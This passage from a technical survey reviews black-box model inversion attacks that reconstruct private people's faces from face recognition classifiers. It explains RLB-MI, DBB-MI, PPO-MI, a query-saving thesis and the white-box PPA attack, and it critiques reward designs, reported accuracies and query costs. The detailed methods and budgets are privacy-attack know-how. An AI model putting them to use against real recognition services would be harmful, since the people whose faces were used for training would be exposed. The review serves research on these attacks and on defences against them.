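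The critic learns by adjusting its predictions to fit the observed rewards, and the actor learns from the critic. Because the critic is a network on the attacker's own computer, the attacker can compute how the predicted return changes with each coordinate of the action and adjust the actor to produce actions with higher predicted returns. A white-box attack would get this gradient from the target model, but RLB-MI gets it from the critic, which is trained on the target model's answers, so the gradient's quality depends on how well the critic has learned.

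"Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness. Besides the reward, the actor earns a bonus proportional to its entropy, a measure of how spread out its actions are. For a single step, the actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] + \beta H$$

where $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the expected reward, $H$ is the entropy and $\beta$ is a weight called the temperature. An actor that settled on the first mediocre face it found would lose the bonus, so the term keeps the search wide for longer.

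The temperature makes the size of the rewards matter. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which latent vector is best, but it makes the entropy bonus ten times smaller relative to the rewards. In tests by Haarnoja and colleagues, the agent acted almost at random when rewards were too small, and when they were too large it learned quickly at first and then got stuck on a poor solution. The weights 2, 2 and 8 in RLB-MI therefore affect how widely the agent explores, as well as how much each term counts. In a later paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), the same group automatically adjusted the temperature during training. Han and colleagues cite the earlier paper and do not list a temperature among their settings.

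Soft actor-critic also guards against overestimates by the critic. Suppose two actions are both worth −10, but the critic estimates them at −8 and −12. An actor that follows the critic picks the first. In general, the actor favors actions with high estimates, so it tends to pick ones the critic has overestimated. The algorithm therefore trains two critics separately and uses the lower of their two predictions. This idea comes from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), which introduced a rival algorithm called TD3.

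OpenAI's tutorial *Soft Actor-Critic* notes that the standard actor squeezes each coordinate of its action into a fixed range. An agent built that way can only propose vectors inside a box in the latent space, which seems to conflict with RLB-MI's claim to search the whole space.

### The training loop

Training for one target identity goes as follows:

1. Draw a random latent vector as the starting state.
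2. Feed it to the actor and get an action.
3. Blend the state and the action to get the next state.
4. Generate the images, submit them to the target model and compute the reward from its scores.
5. Store the state, action, reward and next state in a memory, along with a note of whether the episode has ended.
6. Draw a batch of 256 stored experiences and use them to update the critics and the actor.
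7. Continue from the next state, or return to step 1 if the episode has ended.

Han and colleagues ran 40,000 episodes for each identity, which required at least 40,000 queries. The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 256 units each. They trained a new agent from scratch for each identity, so nothing learned about one person carries over to the next.

Within a single attack, however, RLB-MI keeps more of its past answers than any of the searches described so far. Its memory can hold a million experiences, so after 40,000 it still has them all. With one batch per episode, the program reuses each experience about 256 times on average, and the early ones more often, so the answer to a single early query can still influence the actor at the end of the attack.

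The attacker can obtain a face in two ways. One is to give the trained agent a new random vector and take the resulting image. The other, which Han and colleagues used for their accuracy tests, is to generate images with the agents in each episode and keep the ones with the highest confidence scores.

### The published settings leave only one decision

The paper presents the attack as a search through a sequence of states, but its main experiments use one step per episode and $\alpha = 0$, which makes the search barely sequential. This follows from Han and colleagues' equations, though they do not say it themselves.

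With $\alpha = 0$, the transition rule becomes $s' = a$. The new state and the action are the same vector and give the same image, so $r_1$ and $r_2$ are equal. Write $p(a)$ for the target identity's score on that image and $q(a)$ for the strongest rival's. The reward is then

$$R(a) = 4 \ln p(a) + 8 \ln \max\{\epsilon,\; p(a) - q(a)\}$$

The starting state $s$ does not appear in this formula. Whatever random vector the episode begins with, the same action earns the same reward.

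The discount factor drops out too. In general, the critic learns to predict

$$R + \gamma\,(1-d)\,V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is an estimate of what the agent can still earn from the next state, and $d$ is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. When every episode ends after one step, $d$ is always 1 and the critic learns to predict $R$ alone. The paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.99$ has no effect, and 0.5 would give the same results. Nor does its "soft-update factor" of 0.01 matter, because that number only controls how the program estimates $V(s')$.

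Researchers call such a problem a bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and must find the best one by playing. In RLB-MI, each latent vector is a machine, and the target model gives the same reward each time the attacker tries the same vector. *A View on Deep Reinforcement Learning in System Optimization* (2019) describes bandits as one-step reinforcement learning and remarks that bandit methods often match or outperform more complicated ones.

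The critic in this reduced problem estimates the reward at each point in latent space. Each query adds one measured reward to the critic's training data, and the actor moves towards the points where the estimate is highest. If the estimate there is too high, the next query returns a lower reward than predicted, and training on that result corrects the critic. Bayesian optimisation also chooses queries using a model of past scores, but its model and selection rule are different. The critic may also smooth the cliff in the reward. A small network fitted to points on both sides will tend to form a slope between them, which gives the actor a direction to follow where the true reward is almost flat.

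Engineers use one-step reinforcement learning deliberately. In *Policy-based optimization*, Viquerat, Duvigneau and colleagues (2021) argue that single-step episodes are enough when the best action does not depend on the state. Their agent receives the same input every time, so it can use a smaller network than usual. They describe the method as closely related to evolution strategies such as CMA-ES, the optimiser in CG-MI, because it also shifts a distribution of candidates towards the better ones.

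RLB-MI belongs to the same family but differs in two ways. It uses soft actor-critic, whose standard actor varies each coordinate independently, whereas CMA-ES and the agent of Viquerat and colleagues learn which coordinates should vary together. It also has a critic, which the other two lack.

A state can still be useful in a one-step problem if it carries information. Kim, Kim and You (2022), in *Non-iterative generation of an optimal mesh*, trained a one-step agent to lay out the grid of cells for simulating the flow around a turbine blade. The state was the shape of the blade, so after training, the agent could produce a good grid for a new blade in a single try. The state in RLB-MI is random noise, which both the actor and the critic have to learn to ignore.

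### What a real sequence would add

The problem is sequential because $\alpha$ is above zero, so part of the old state survives each action and the outcome depends on the previous state. If $\alpha$ were zero, each action would completely replace the state, and the best choice at every step would be the best vector, however long the episode.

The second reward term discourages the agent from using extreme actions to reach a good state quickly. Suppose that, in a single coordinate, the state is at −1, the best face is at 1, and $\alpha = 0.9$. To reach 1 in one step, the agent would have to choose an action of 19, since 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 19 = 1. The generator's inputs practically never reach 19, so the action's own image would probably be nonsense and score badly on the second term. An action of 1 produces an image that scores well, but it moves the state only to −0.8.

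The agent therefore needs several steps, so the rest of the MDP now matters. The discount factor sets how much a good face later is worth compared with a slightly better one now. The critic estimates the reward the agent can still earn from each state. A route through poor faces may be worthwhile if it leads to a better region. Designers of aerofoils and similar shapes face the same choice between one step and many. *A review on deep reinforcement learning for fluid mechanics* (2021) calls optimisation "direct" when the agent proposes the finished shape at once and "incremental" when it modifies a shape step by step. The published version of RLB-MI uses direct optimisation.

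Han and colleagues saw variety as the main benefit of a higher $\alpha$. When $\alpha = 0$, the agent concentrates on one highest-scoring face, whereas a higher $\alpha$ makes the final vector retain some influence from its random start, so different starts give different faces. They trained agents with various values of $\alpha$ against one identity, generated 1,000 images from each, and measured the images' coverage and density relative to the real photos. Coverage is the share of real photos with at least one generated image close by, and density reflects how closely the generated images cluster around the real ones. As $\alpha$ rose, coverage rose and attack accuracy fell, while density stayed roughly level.

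The highest value shown in the paper is 0.97. The paper does not give the number of steps per episode for this test, though it was presumably more than one. At 0.97, the starting state would still make up 97% of the vector after one step, 30% after 40 steps, and about 5% after 100.

This variety is of little use to an attacker who wants one recognisable likeness, but it matters more to one who wants to know how a person looks across different photos or hopes to approximate a particular photo.

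### The results in 2023

The main test used three target models trained on the 1,000 private identities from CelebA. All the attacks shared one GAN except KED-MI, which trains its own, and the inversion network of Yang and colleagues, which uses none. KED-MI is a white-box attack from 2021 whose GAN learns from the target model's outputs as well as from public photos. Han and colleagues considered it the strongest white-box attack at the time. The attack accuracies were:

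| Attack | Access | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | Face.evoLVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KED-MI | white-box | 70.3% | 76.5% | 74.1% |
| GMI | white-box | 18.5% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| RLB-MI | scores | 65.9% | 80.4% | 79.3% |
| MIRROR | scores | 41.3% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| BREP-MI | labels | 58.1% | 72.9% | 72.1% |

RLB-MI beat both other black-box attacks on all three models and beat KED-MI on two. On VGG16, KED-MI had higher accuracy, but RLB-MI's images were about 2% closer to the real photos in the evaluation classifier's feature space.

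MIRROR was at a disadvantage in this comparison because An and colleagues designed it to breed and clip StyleGAN's style vectors, which the shared low-resolution GAN lacks. RLB-MI was well suited to 64 by 64 pixels, but it fell far behind in the later high-resolution test by Liu and colleagues.

RLB-MI's lead was less secure on smaller datasets. Against a model trained on the 50 private identities of PubFig83, RLB-MI scored 42% and BREP-MI 40%. If each attack submitted one image per person, as those round figures suggest, RLB-MI succeeded on just one more person. The gap was wider on FaceScrub, with 200 identities, where RLB-MI scored 47.5%, KED-MI 40.0% and BREP-MI 32.5%.

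RLB-MI's lead on CelebA also narrowed when the public photos changed. With a generator trained on FFHQ, RLB-MI's accuracy on the Face.evoLVe model dropped from 79.3% to 43.3%. KED-MI reached 42.7% and BREP-MI 41.0%. Han and colleagues suggest that differences in cropping, lighting, age and gender may explain the drop.

RLB-MI was also tested on handwritten digits, with a generator trained on letters. The evaluation classifier recognised all 100 of RLB-MI's digits, against 98 for KED-MI and 96 for BREP-MI. The task has only ten classes and simple images, so it does little to distinguish the methods.

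Much of RLB-MI's accuracy depends on the margin term $r_3$ in its reward. When Han and colleagues repeated the attack on the Face.evoLVe model without this term, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 57.6%, well below BREP-MI's 72.1% and not far above MIRROR's 53.0%. The agent alone therefore did not put RLB-MI ahead of both methods. They did not test MIRROR with the same margin term, so it is unclear how much of RLB-MI's lead comes from reinforcement learning.

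Removing the term also shrinks the magnitude of the reward, from −144.6 to −15.6 for the image with scores of 0.02 and 0.30. At a fixed temperature, smaller rewards make soft actor-critic act more randomly, so some of the lost accuracy may come from poorly balanced exploration. Rescaling the remaining terms would have separated this effect from that of losing the term itself.

**How much is due to the choice of agent?** On the same target model, the accuracy depended heavily on the learning algorithm:

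| Agent | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| DDPG | 38.0% |
| TD3 | 67.7% |
| Soft actor-critic | 79.3% |

DDPG is an older algorithm with one critic and an actor that produces a single action instead of a distribution over actions. TD3 adds a second critic to DDPG, updates the actor less often, and adds a little noise to the actions used to estimate future value. Han and colleagues attribute the success of soft actor-critic to its robustness in noisy and complex environments. They point out that the agent gets a new random vector in every episode and that the confidence score is very sensitive to these vectors.

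With $\alpha = 0$, that explanation is only partly right. The starting vector is a source of noise for the networks, but it affects the score only if the actor's action depends on it. The one-step setting also removes most of the difference between TD3 and DDPG, because Fujimoto and colleagues designed the second critic and the added noise to improve the estimate of future value, and a one-step episode has no future value. If all three agents ran with the published settings, the 30-point gap between DDPG and TD3 must come from TD3's less frequent actor updates or from implementation details, such as how much random exploration each agent did.

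Soft actor-critic loses less than TD3 does in a one-step problem. As OpenAI explains, it also uses the lower of its two critics' predictions when it updates the actor, which TD3 does not do. This protection against overestimated values still works with only one step, as does the entropy bonus, and either could explain soft actor-critic's lead over TD3.

**More episodes can make the result worse.** Han and colleagues measured accuracy at every thousand episodes up to 40,000. It rose quickly and then levelled off. It peaked at 25,000 episodes on PubFig83 and 36,000 on FaceScrub, then declined on both. They attribute the decline to overfitting, in which the target model's confidence in the images keeps rising after their resemblance to the person, as measured by the evaluation classifier, has stopped improving.

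They also observe that accuracy levels off earlier when the model has fewer classes, and advise choosing the number of episodes to suit the dataset. That is easy for a researcher who has the private photos and can train an evaluation classifier, but an attacker cannot measure accuracy this way and, as with DarkerBB, cannot tell when to stop.

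## What did later reinforcement learning attacks change?

With its published settings, RLB-MI trains one agent per person to find one high-scoring face. Later attacks kept its rule for blending the state with the agent's action but changed other parts. DBB-MI searches for a distribution of latent vectors, PPO-MI computes the agent's reward from labels alone, and a master's thesis from the Indian Statistical Institute tries to replace most queries with predictions.

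### DBB-MI: searching for a distribution

In *Distributional Black-Box Model Inversion Attack with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bao, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue that a single latent vector contains too little private information for an accurate reconstruction. Their attack, DBB-MI, searches for a normal distribution over latent vectors, with a separate mean and spread for each coordinate. The attacker then draws vectors from it, and each one should give a different picture of the same person. KED-MI had already searched for such a distribution with white-box access, but DBB-MI needs only the model's outputs. A journal version followed in 2025.

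One agent chooses the means and another chooses the spreads. The search for one identity goes as follows:

1. Draw a random starting mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ for every coordinate.
2. Show both sets of numbers to both agents. One proposes new means $\mu_a$, and the other proposes new spreads $\sigma_a$.
3. Blend each proposal with the starting values, so that the new means are $\mu' = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\mu_a$, and likewise for the spreads.
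4. Draw latent vectors from four combinations of these means and spreads, and query the target model with the images.
5. Compute a reward for each agent and store the experience in memory.
6. Once the memory holds enough experiences, draw a batch of 256 and update both agents.
7. Return to step 1, for 40,000 rounds in total.

The rewards are

$$R_\mu = w_1 r_{\text{new}} + w_2 r_{\text{prop}} + w_3 r_\mu + w_4 r_c$$

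$$R_\sigma = w_1 r_{\text{new}} + w_2 r_{\text{prop}} + w_3 r_\sigma + w_4 r_c$$

The first three terms in each line are logarithms of the target identity's confidence score. They differ in where the latent vector comes from:

| Term | Means | Spreads | Which agent receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_{\text{new}}$ | blended | blended | both |
| $r_{\text{prop}}$ | proposed | proposed | both |
| $r_\mu$ | blended | starting | the agent for the means |
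| $r_\sigma$ | starting | blended | the agent for the spreads |

The separate terms help assign credit. If the new means improve the images but the new spreads make them worse, $r_\mu$ tends to rise and $r_\sigma$ tends to fall, so each agent learns the effect of its own change.

The last term, $r_c$, penalizes images with a low score for the target. Bao and colleagues say it prevents confusion with other identities, but its formula contains only the target's score, whereas RLB-MI's margin term compares that score with the highest score among the other identities. Under $r_c$, an image that scores 0.40 for the target gets the same penalty whether the highest-scoring other identity has 0.10 or 0.55.

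DBB-MI makes four queries a round, one for each image, so 40,000 rounds take 160,000 queries per identity, about four times as many as RLB-MI.

The agents learn with MADDPG, an algorithm from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). Each agent has an actor and a separate critic, which allows the agents to have different or even conflicting rewards. During training, each critic also receives information about the other agents' behaviour. Without this information, an agent's rewards would seem to change for no reason whenever another agent acted differently. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that few people still use MADDPG itself, although many later algorithms adopted its centralised critic.

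### Does the search need two agents?

Bao and colleagues claim that searching for a distribution, unlike searching for a latent vector, is not an MDP. They argue that a distribution makes the state more complex and that its means and spreads interact, so they treat the search as a stochastic game, which extends an MDP to several players with their own rewards.

The conclusion does not follow. An MDP's state and action can each be any list of numbers, including all the means and spreads together. The reward in DBB-MI is partly random because it depends on which latent vectors the program draws, but MDPs allow random rewards. A single agent can also handle an action whose parts interact. In RLB-MI, one agent chooses every coordinate of a latent vector, and those coordinates interact too.

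Conflicting rewards would be a better reason to use a game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that one policy can control all the agents' actions if their separate rewards can be combined into a single number, which may be impossible when their interests conflict. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that ordinary single-agent algorithms apply if all the agents share one reward and act as one decision maker. In DBB-MI, the attacker defines both rewards and has only one goal, to find a distribution whose images score well. The attacker could therefore add the two rewards or use $r_{\text{new}}$ alone.

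It is also hard to see what the agents would compete over. Take a single coordinate in which the logarithm of the confidence score is $-(z-1)^2$, so that the best face is at $z = 1$. Averaged over the distribution, this gives

$$-(\mu-1)^2 - \sigma^2$$

The best mean is 1 and the best spread is 0, and neither depends on the value chosen for the other. Real target models are more complicated, but both agents still benefit from higher confidence in the same person.

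The example also shows a problem with the goal of variety. The best spread is zero, which reduces the distribution to a single face, and nothing in DBB-MI's reward favours a wider spread. Variety can come only from regions where the confidence score is nearly flat, or from the part of the random starting values that survives the blending. Bao and colleagues increase $\alpha$ during training and write that this limits diversity, whereas Han and colleagues had found the opposite in RLB-MI.

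RLB-MI already comes close to a distributional search with one agent. Its actor outputs a mean and a spread for every latent coordinate, and its entropy bonus rewards a wide spread.

Bao and colleagues support their choice with a comparison of three multi-agent algorithms on a VGG16 model. MADDPG reached an attack accuracy of 85.8%, VDN 46.2% and IQL 34.1%. They present VDN as fully cooperative and IQL as fully competitive, and conclude that the problem is a mixture of the two. But in IQL each agent learns independently and treats the others as part of its environment, whether or not their goals conflict. VDN and IQL also come from a family of methods designed to choose from a limited set of actions, so they may have struggled with continuous means and spreads. Testing the stochastic-game claim would require a single agent that outputs both means and spreads, which the comparison does not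 include.

Bao and colleagues' DBB-MI is another one-step search, because each round starts from a new random distribution and each agent acts only once. When $\alpha$ is above zero, the starting distribution affects the reward, unlike in RLB-MI's published settings, but no action affects a later action. Yet the algorithm uses a discount factor of 0.99, and its stored experiences don't record that the episode has ended. If the critics use the standard update, they add the estimated value of a next step that never happens.

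### DBB-MI's results

The preprint gives these attack accuracies, under a stricter rule than usual that requires the target model to agree with the evaluation classifier:

| Private data | Public data | KED-MI | RLB-MI | DBB-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (VGG16) | CelebA | 68.4% | 64.2% | 85.8% |
| CelebA (FaceNet64) | CelebA | 76.6% | 80.4% | 91.6% |
| CelebA (ResNet-152) | CelebA | 82.6% | 81.2% | 89.8% |
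| FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 35.5% | 42.0% | 37.5% |
| PubFig83 | PubFig83 | 38.0% | 40.0% | 56.0% |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 40.8% | 40.2% | 53.2% |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 31.5% | 35.5% | 49.0% |
| PubFig83 | FFHQ | 34.0% | 36.0% | 70.0% |

DBB-MI beat RLB-MI in every setting except FaceScrub with matching public photos. The 33.6% improvement that Bao and colleagues highlight is relative, equal to 21.6 percentage points on VGG16.

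DBB-MI did better on FaceScrub and PubFig83 with generators trained on FFHQ photos than with generators trained on photos from the same dataset, but RLB-MI did worse on both with the same FFHQ generators. FFHQ may have helped DBB-MI because it includes far more people than the usual public parts of FaceScrub and PubFig83, which cover only 330 and 33. Bao and colleagues do not explain why only one attack benefited.

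It is also unclear what produced DBB-MI's gains on CelebA. Its algorithm, MADDPG, extends DDPG, which reached only 38.0% when Han and colleagues tried it in RLB-MI against Face.evoLVe. DBB-MI scored 91.6% against FaceNet64, and Bao and colleagues cite the same source for that architecture. But besides adding a second agent, DBB-MI has a different reward, uses many more queries, and explores by drawing random vectors from each distribution.

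Bao and colleagues also tested the distributions themselves. They drew 500 random vectors from each one and measured the share of images that matched the target label. In 68% of the distributions, more than half of the draws succeeded. In the other 32%, at most half did, so the average success rate of a single random draw cannot exceed

$$0.68 \times 100\% + 0.32 \times 50\% = 84\%$$

and is probably well below that. When both the private and the public photos came from CelebA, all three of DBB-MI's accuracies were higher than 84%. If the tested distributions were typical, those accuracies must involve some selection among draws. Selection is perfectly possible for an attacker, who can submit several images and keep the one with the highest score, but it costs further queries.

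The quality of the draws varied a lot. In a distribution where 96% of draws succeeded, 58% had a confidence score above 0.9. In one where 58% succeeded, fewer than half scored above 0.5. The sample images show the same people with different expressions, hair and lighting. However, unlike Han and colleagues, Bao and colleagues did not measure coverage of the real photos, so it is unclear how much of this variety matches them.

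### PPO-MI: rewards from labels

In *PPO-MI*, the independent researcher Xinpeng Shou replaces soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO limits how far each update can change the actor, so one batch of misleadingly good results does not push it far in a bad direction. PPO normally learns from recent experience and then discards it, whereas RLB-MI stores its experiences and reuses each one hundreds of times, a considerable advantage when queries are limited.

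Shou describes the action as a modification to the latent vector, but uses the transition rule from RLB-MI, which treats the action as a complete vector and moves the state towards it.

The larger change is in the reward. The attacker can see the confidence scores, but the reward uses only the labels of two images, one from the state $s$ and one from the action $a$. It gives 2 points for each image that the target model labels as the target identity. A bonus of $8\beta$ for exploration applies when the two labels differ, with $\beta$ setting its size:

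| State's label | Action's label | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| target | target | 4 |
| target | someone else | $2 + 8\beta$ |
| someone else | target | $2 + 8\beta$ |
| person A | person B | $8\beta$ |
| person A | person A | 0 |

The paper gives no value for $\beta$. If $\beta$ is above 0.25, the agent earns more when only one image hits the target than when both do. Above 0.5, it also earns more when the images show two different wrong people than when both hit the target. At $\beta = 1$, the reward is 4 for two hits, 10 for one hit and 8 for two different wrong people.

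How much this matters depends on the episode length, which the paper does not state either. In a one-step episode, the state is a random vector that almost never shows the target. An action that hits the target then earns $2 + 8\beta$ and a miss earns at most $8\beta$, so the agent still has a reason to find the target. In a longer episode with a low $\alpha$, the agent could earn more by alternating between the target and someone else than by staying on the target.

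PPO-MI's reward depends on the predicted label, not on the target's score. If the strongest rival scores 0.30, raising the target's score from 0.02 to 0.29 doesn't change the reward because the label stays the same. At 0.31 the label changes and the image gets the full 2 points, with no further increase even if the score reaches 0.97. Until an image first gets the target label, the agent has no information about which faces are closer to the target. The exploration bonus encourages it to try different people but doesn't guide it towards the right one.

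After the first hit, the agent can learn more than whether a point gets the target label, because PPO's actor draws its actions at random. Suppose that in one coordinate the model assigns the target label to everything between 0 and 4, and the actor's draws have a standard deviation of 1. About 54% of the draws succeed if their mean is 0.1, and about 95% if it is 2. The average reward is therefore higher near the middle of the region, which BREP-MI uses its spheres to find. The effect disappears if the actor narrows its spread too early, since a very narrow distribution near the edge also succeeds almost every time.

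A reward like this could work against a service that returns only the name of the best match. The attacker would still need to find, by chance, a first image that the service labels as the target, as in BREP-MI. PPO-MI also keeps the latent vector with the best "score" during training, but a label-only attacker could not rank successful faces by confidence.

**The reported accuracies.** On CelebA, PubFig83 and FaceScrub, the paper gives PPO-MI 79.7%, 44.3% and 48.5%, against 76.3%, 41.5% and 43.1% for RLB-MI. Broken down by target model, PPO-MI has 79.7% on Face.evoLVe, 82.3% on ResNet-152 and 72.6% on VGG16. These would be modest but consistent gains if the rest of the paper agreed with them. It has several contradictions:

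- The text says that PPO-MI reached 79.7% on VGG16. The comparison of target models assigns that figure to Face.evoLVe.
- The text says that 79.7% surpasses KED-MI's 82.4%. A table gives KED-MI 72.4%, so this may be a typing error.
- The row for attacks on CelebA with FFHQ as public data is blank.
- With FFHQ as public data, PPO-MI's accuracy on PubFig83 is 85.3%, almost twice the figure for matching photos. The paper offers no explanation.
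- One table lists 20,000 queries for PPO-MI, but the text says that it trained for 40,000 episodes. Each episode needs labels for at least two images, which makes 80,000 queries.
- The paper says that the target models trained on the public identities. If so, they never saw the private people whose faces the attack is supposed to recover.

Shou's tables also omit the promised standard deviations over three runs. With this many errors, the 3.4-point lead over RLB-MI on CelebA is weak evidence that PPO or the label-based reward improves the attack.

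### Predicting scores to save queries

RLB-MI makes one query per episode, which adds up to 40,000 queries for each person. Nandi (2025), in *Multi Trajectory Guided Model Inversion Attacks*, tries to avoid most of these queries by training a network to predict the target model's confidence score. The design borrows from EfficientZero, a reinforcement learning system that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan.

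It has five networks. A representation network turns the latent vector into a hidden state of 256 numbers. A dynamics network predicts the next hidden state after an action, and a reward network predicts the confidence score from a hidden state. A policy network proposes actions, and a value network estimates future rewards.

In most steps, the program draws ten random candidate actions, predicts the score each would lead to, and takes the best. In the remaining steps, it takes a random action to explore. It then blends the action with the current latent vector, using an $\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.3. The program queries the target model in only 10% of steps. The true scores from those queries train the reward network, which predicts the scores for the other steps.

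The stated training loss covers only the dynamics and reward networks, so it doesn't train the policy and value networks. The candidates come from a normal distribution rather than from the policy. In practice, the method is a random search that uses predicted scores to choose among ten vectors at a time. The "trajectories" in the title are one step long, and Nandi leaves multi-step tree search to future work.

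The dynamics network also seems unnecessary, because the blending rule gives the next latent vector exactly, whereas a program playing a video game has to learn what its moves do. Only the target model's response is unknown, and RLB-MI's critic already predicts it in a one-step episode. Nandi's method differs by acting on predictions without checking most of them, which saves queries but leaves errors uncorrected for longer.

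Attack accuracy was about 10% on a VGG16 model trained on 1,000 people from CelebA. Random guessing would give 0.1%, so the reconstructed images contained some information about identity. The target model correctly classified only 60.92% of its validation images, and the evaluation classifier 64.77%, so some good likenesses may have been counted as failures.

Nandi reports using 400 queries, but the other settings imply about 4,000, since the attack queries on 10% of 40,000 training steps. The thesis compares its 400 queries with 40,000 for GMI, but GMI is a white-box attack that follows gradients. A more useful baseline would submit the same number of random faces and keep the best one for each person, as in MIRROR's initial pool. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether the networks contribute anything.

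### Longer episodes and reusable agents

None of these attacks tests whether a long sequence of decisions helps. DBB-MI takes one step per round, the PPO-MI paper does not state its episode length, and Nandi's program plans only one step ahead. Like RLB-MI, DBB-MI and PPO-MI start new agents for every target identity. No published attack appears to use reinforcement learning with clearly longer episodes or to reuse an agent across identities, although a little-known one may exist.

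Reusing an agent could save many queries. If the agent's state included the target identity, one query to a model that covers 1,000 people could provide 1,000 training examples, one from each person's score.

But the agent could not simply apply what it had learned to a new person. The turbine-blade agent of Kim and colleagues could use the shape of a new blade as a guide to the right grid, whereas a class number in a face recogniser does not indicate what that person looks like. The attack agent would still have to learn each face from the target model's scores.

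## Why have black-box attacks trailed white-box attacks?

In 2023, Han and colleagues reported that RLB-MI, which uses only confidence scores, beat the leading white-box attack on two of three target models. Two years later, Li and colleagues ran RLB-MI at higher resolution against a face recogniser that covers 8,631 people. It recovered 43% of the people they targeted, while a white-box attack from 2022 recovered all of them. The lack of gradients could explain this gap, but so could the two attacks' different generators, loss functions and ways of choosing the final image.

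### PPA, the stronger white-box attack

The attack that recovered everyone is PPA, the "Plug & Play" attack that also beat CG-MI. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, designed it to work with a StyleGAN2 that somebody else has already trained. For each target identity, it goes as follows:

1. Draw about 2,000 random latent vectors, turn them into style vectors and query the target model with the images and their mirror images. Keep the 200 style vectors with the highest confidence for the target.
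2. Improve each of them by gradient descent. At every step, crop and resize the image to resemble the private photos, then crop it again at random.
3. Cut 100 random crops from each finished image, average the target's score over them, and keep the 50 images with the highest averages.

The third step removes adversarial examples. Struppek and colleagues show three images that look nothing like the target but have scores close to 1. Their average scores fell to nearly 0 under random crops, whereas good likenesses kept their scores.

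To see which parts of PPA mattered, they changed one at a time and repeated the attack on a model trained on FaceScrub:

| Change to PPA | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.95% |
| No random cropping | 92.48% |
| No initial selection | 90.25% |
| No centre cropping | 84.48% |
| No final selection | 80.46% |
| Discriminator term added to the loss | 79.43% |
| Cross-entropy loss instead of PPA's own | 76.02% |
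| BigGAN instead of StyleGAN2 | 57.66% |

Every version in the table has full access to gradients, yet the accuracies differ by up to 36 percentage points. The BigGAN figure probably exaggerates the effect of generator type, since Struppek and colleagues trained that network themselves and expect more tuning to improve it. Most of PPA's good choices don't need gradients, so a black-box attacker could copy them.

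### The price of a gradient in queries

In a latent space with 512 coordinates, a white-box attacker gets the slope along every coordinate from one backward pass, a calculation that runs through the networks from output to input. A black-box attacker can estimate the same slopes by finite differences, querying the current vector and then querying again after nudging each coordinate, which takes 513 queries. Li and colleagues count 80,000 queries for an RLB-MI attack on one person, or two for each of its 40,000 episodes. That many queries would allow about 156 steps with finite differences.

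For a single latent vector, 156 steps would be plenty. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* describes PPA runs with only 50 steps per vector. But PPA improves 200 vectors for each person, which takes 10,000 gradients at 50 steps each. A black-box attacker would need about 5.1 million queries to measure them all, which would cost at least 5,100 dollars at a tenth of a cent per call.

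The number of queries needed also rises with the size of the search space. If the attacker varies 14 of StyleGAN2's style vectors separately, there are 7,168 coordinates, and 80,000 queries allow only 11 steps. A white-box attacker still needs only one backward pass per step. IF-GMI, another white-box attack, also adjusts the features inside StyleGAN2. Gradients therefore make it practical to search spaces that a black-box attacker can barely use.

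The gradient is a poorer guide than one might expect. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) found that gradients with respect to the pixels are very noisy. At any given face, the generator can change the image only along one direction per latent coordinate and combinations of those directions. They measured how much of the pixel gradient lies in those directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random vector scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is the number of latent coordinates and $d$ the number of pixel values. With 100 coordinates and 12,288 pixel values, that is 0.09. The real gradients scored only slightly higher than random vectors, and their scores stayed low throughout the attack even as the model's confidence rose.

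Most of the pixel gradient therefore points toward changes that the generator cannot make. A white-box attack discards that part when it passes the gradient back through the generator. A black-box attacker who makes small changes to the latent coordinates never measures that part, so they are missing 512 useful numbers per step rather than thousands of pixel slopes. Peng and colleagues also improved existing white-box attacks by averaging the gradient over slightly altered copies of each image. The exact slope at one point is evidently not the best direction to follow, so a rough estimate of it may hurt a black-box attack less than the query counts suggest.

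### Starting far from the target

Any search is easier if it starts near its goal. Random faces rarely give an attacker such a start, as Li and colleagues found when they counted the people to whom the 8,631-person model assigned no generated faces. The last column gives the share to expect if the model assigned faces to everyone with equal probability:

| Faces submitted | People with none, CelebA generator | People with none, FFHQ generator | Equal probability |
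|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88.1% | 84.5% | 74.9% |
| 5,000 | 82.4% | 75.7% | 56.0% |
| 10,000 | 74.9% | 66.0% | 31.4% |
| 20,000 | 65.9% | 53.8% | 9.9% |

If each generated face were equally likely to get any person's label, 20,000 faces would reach nine people in ten, but the CelebA generator reached about one in three. More draws help little because they come from the same distribution. If one in a million of the generator's faces gets a certain person's label, there is a 96% chance that none of 40,000 draws will get it. The attacker needed about 5 queries for each newly reached person when going from 2,500 to 5,000 faces, and about 13 when going from 10,000 to 20,000. The attacker also cannot choose who the new people are.

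Li and colleagues attribute the uneven coverage to differences between the datasets in how facial features combine. A more powerful generator trained on the same photos barely improved coverage, and mostly the same people received the most faces. Training on more varied photos helped more, as the FFHQ column shows. Some people are easy to reach with either set of photos. After 20,000 draws, the two generators' lists of the 300 people who received the most faces had 61 people in common, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

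Label-only attacks are the only ones that need a face with the right label before they can start. White-box attackers draw their starting vectors from the same generators as black-box attackers, so those vectors are just as poor, but they can use gradients to move far from a bad starting point. PPA lost less than 4 points when it started from random vectors instead of the best of 2,000. But that test used FaceScrub, which has only 530 people, and PPA's starting vectors might matter more when the model covers thousands.

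### Scores that stop changing

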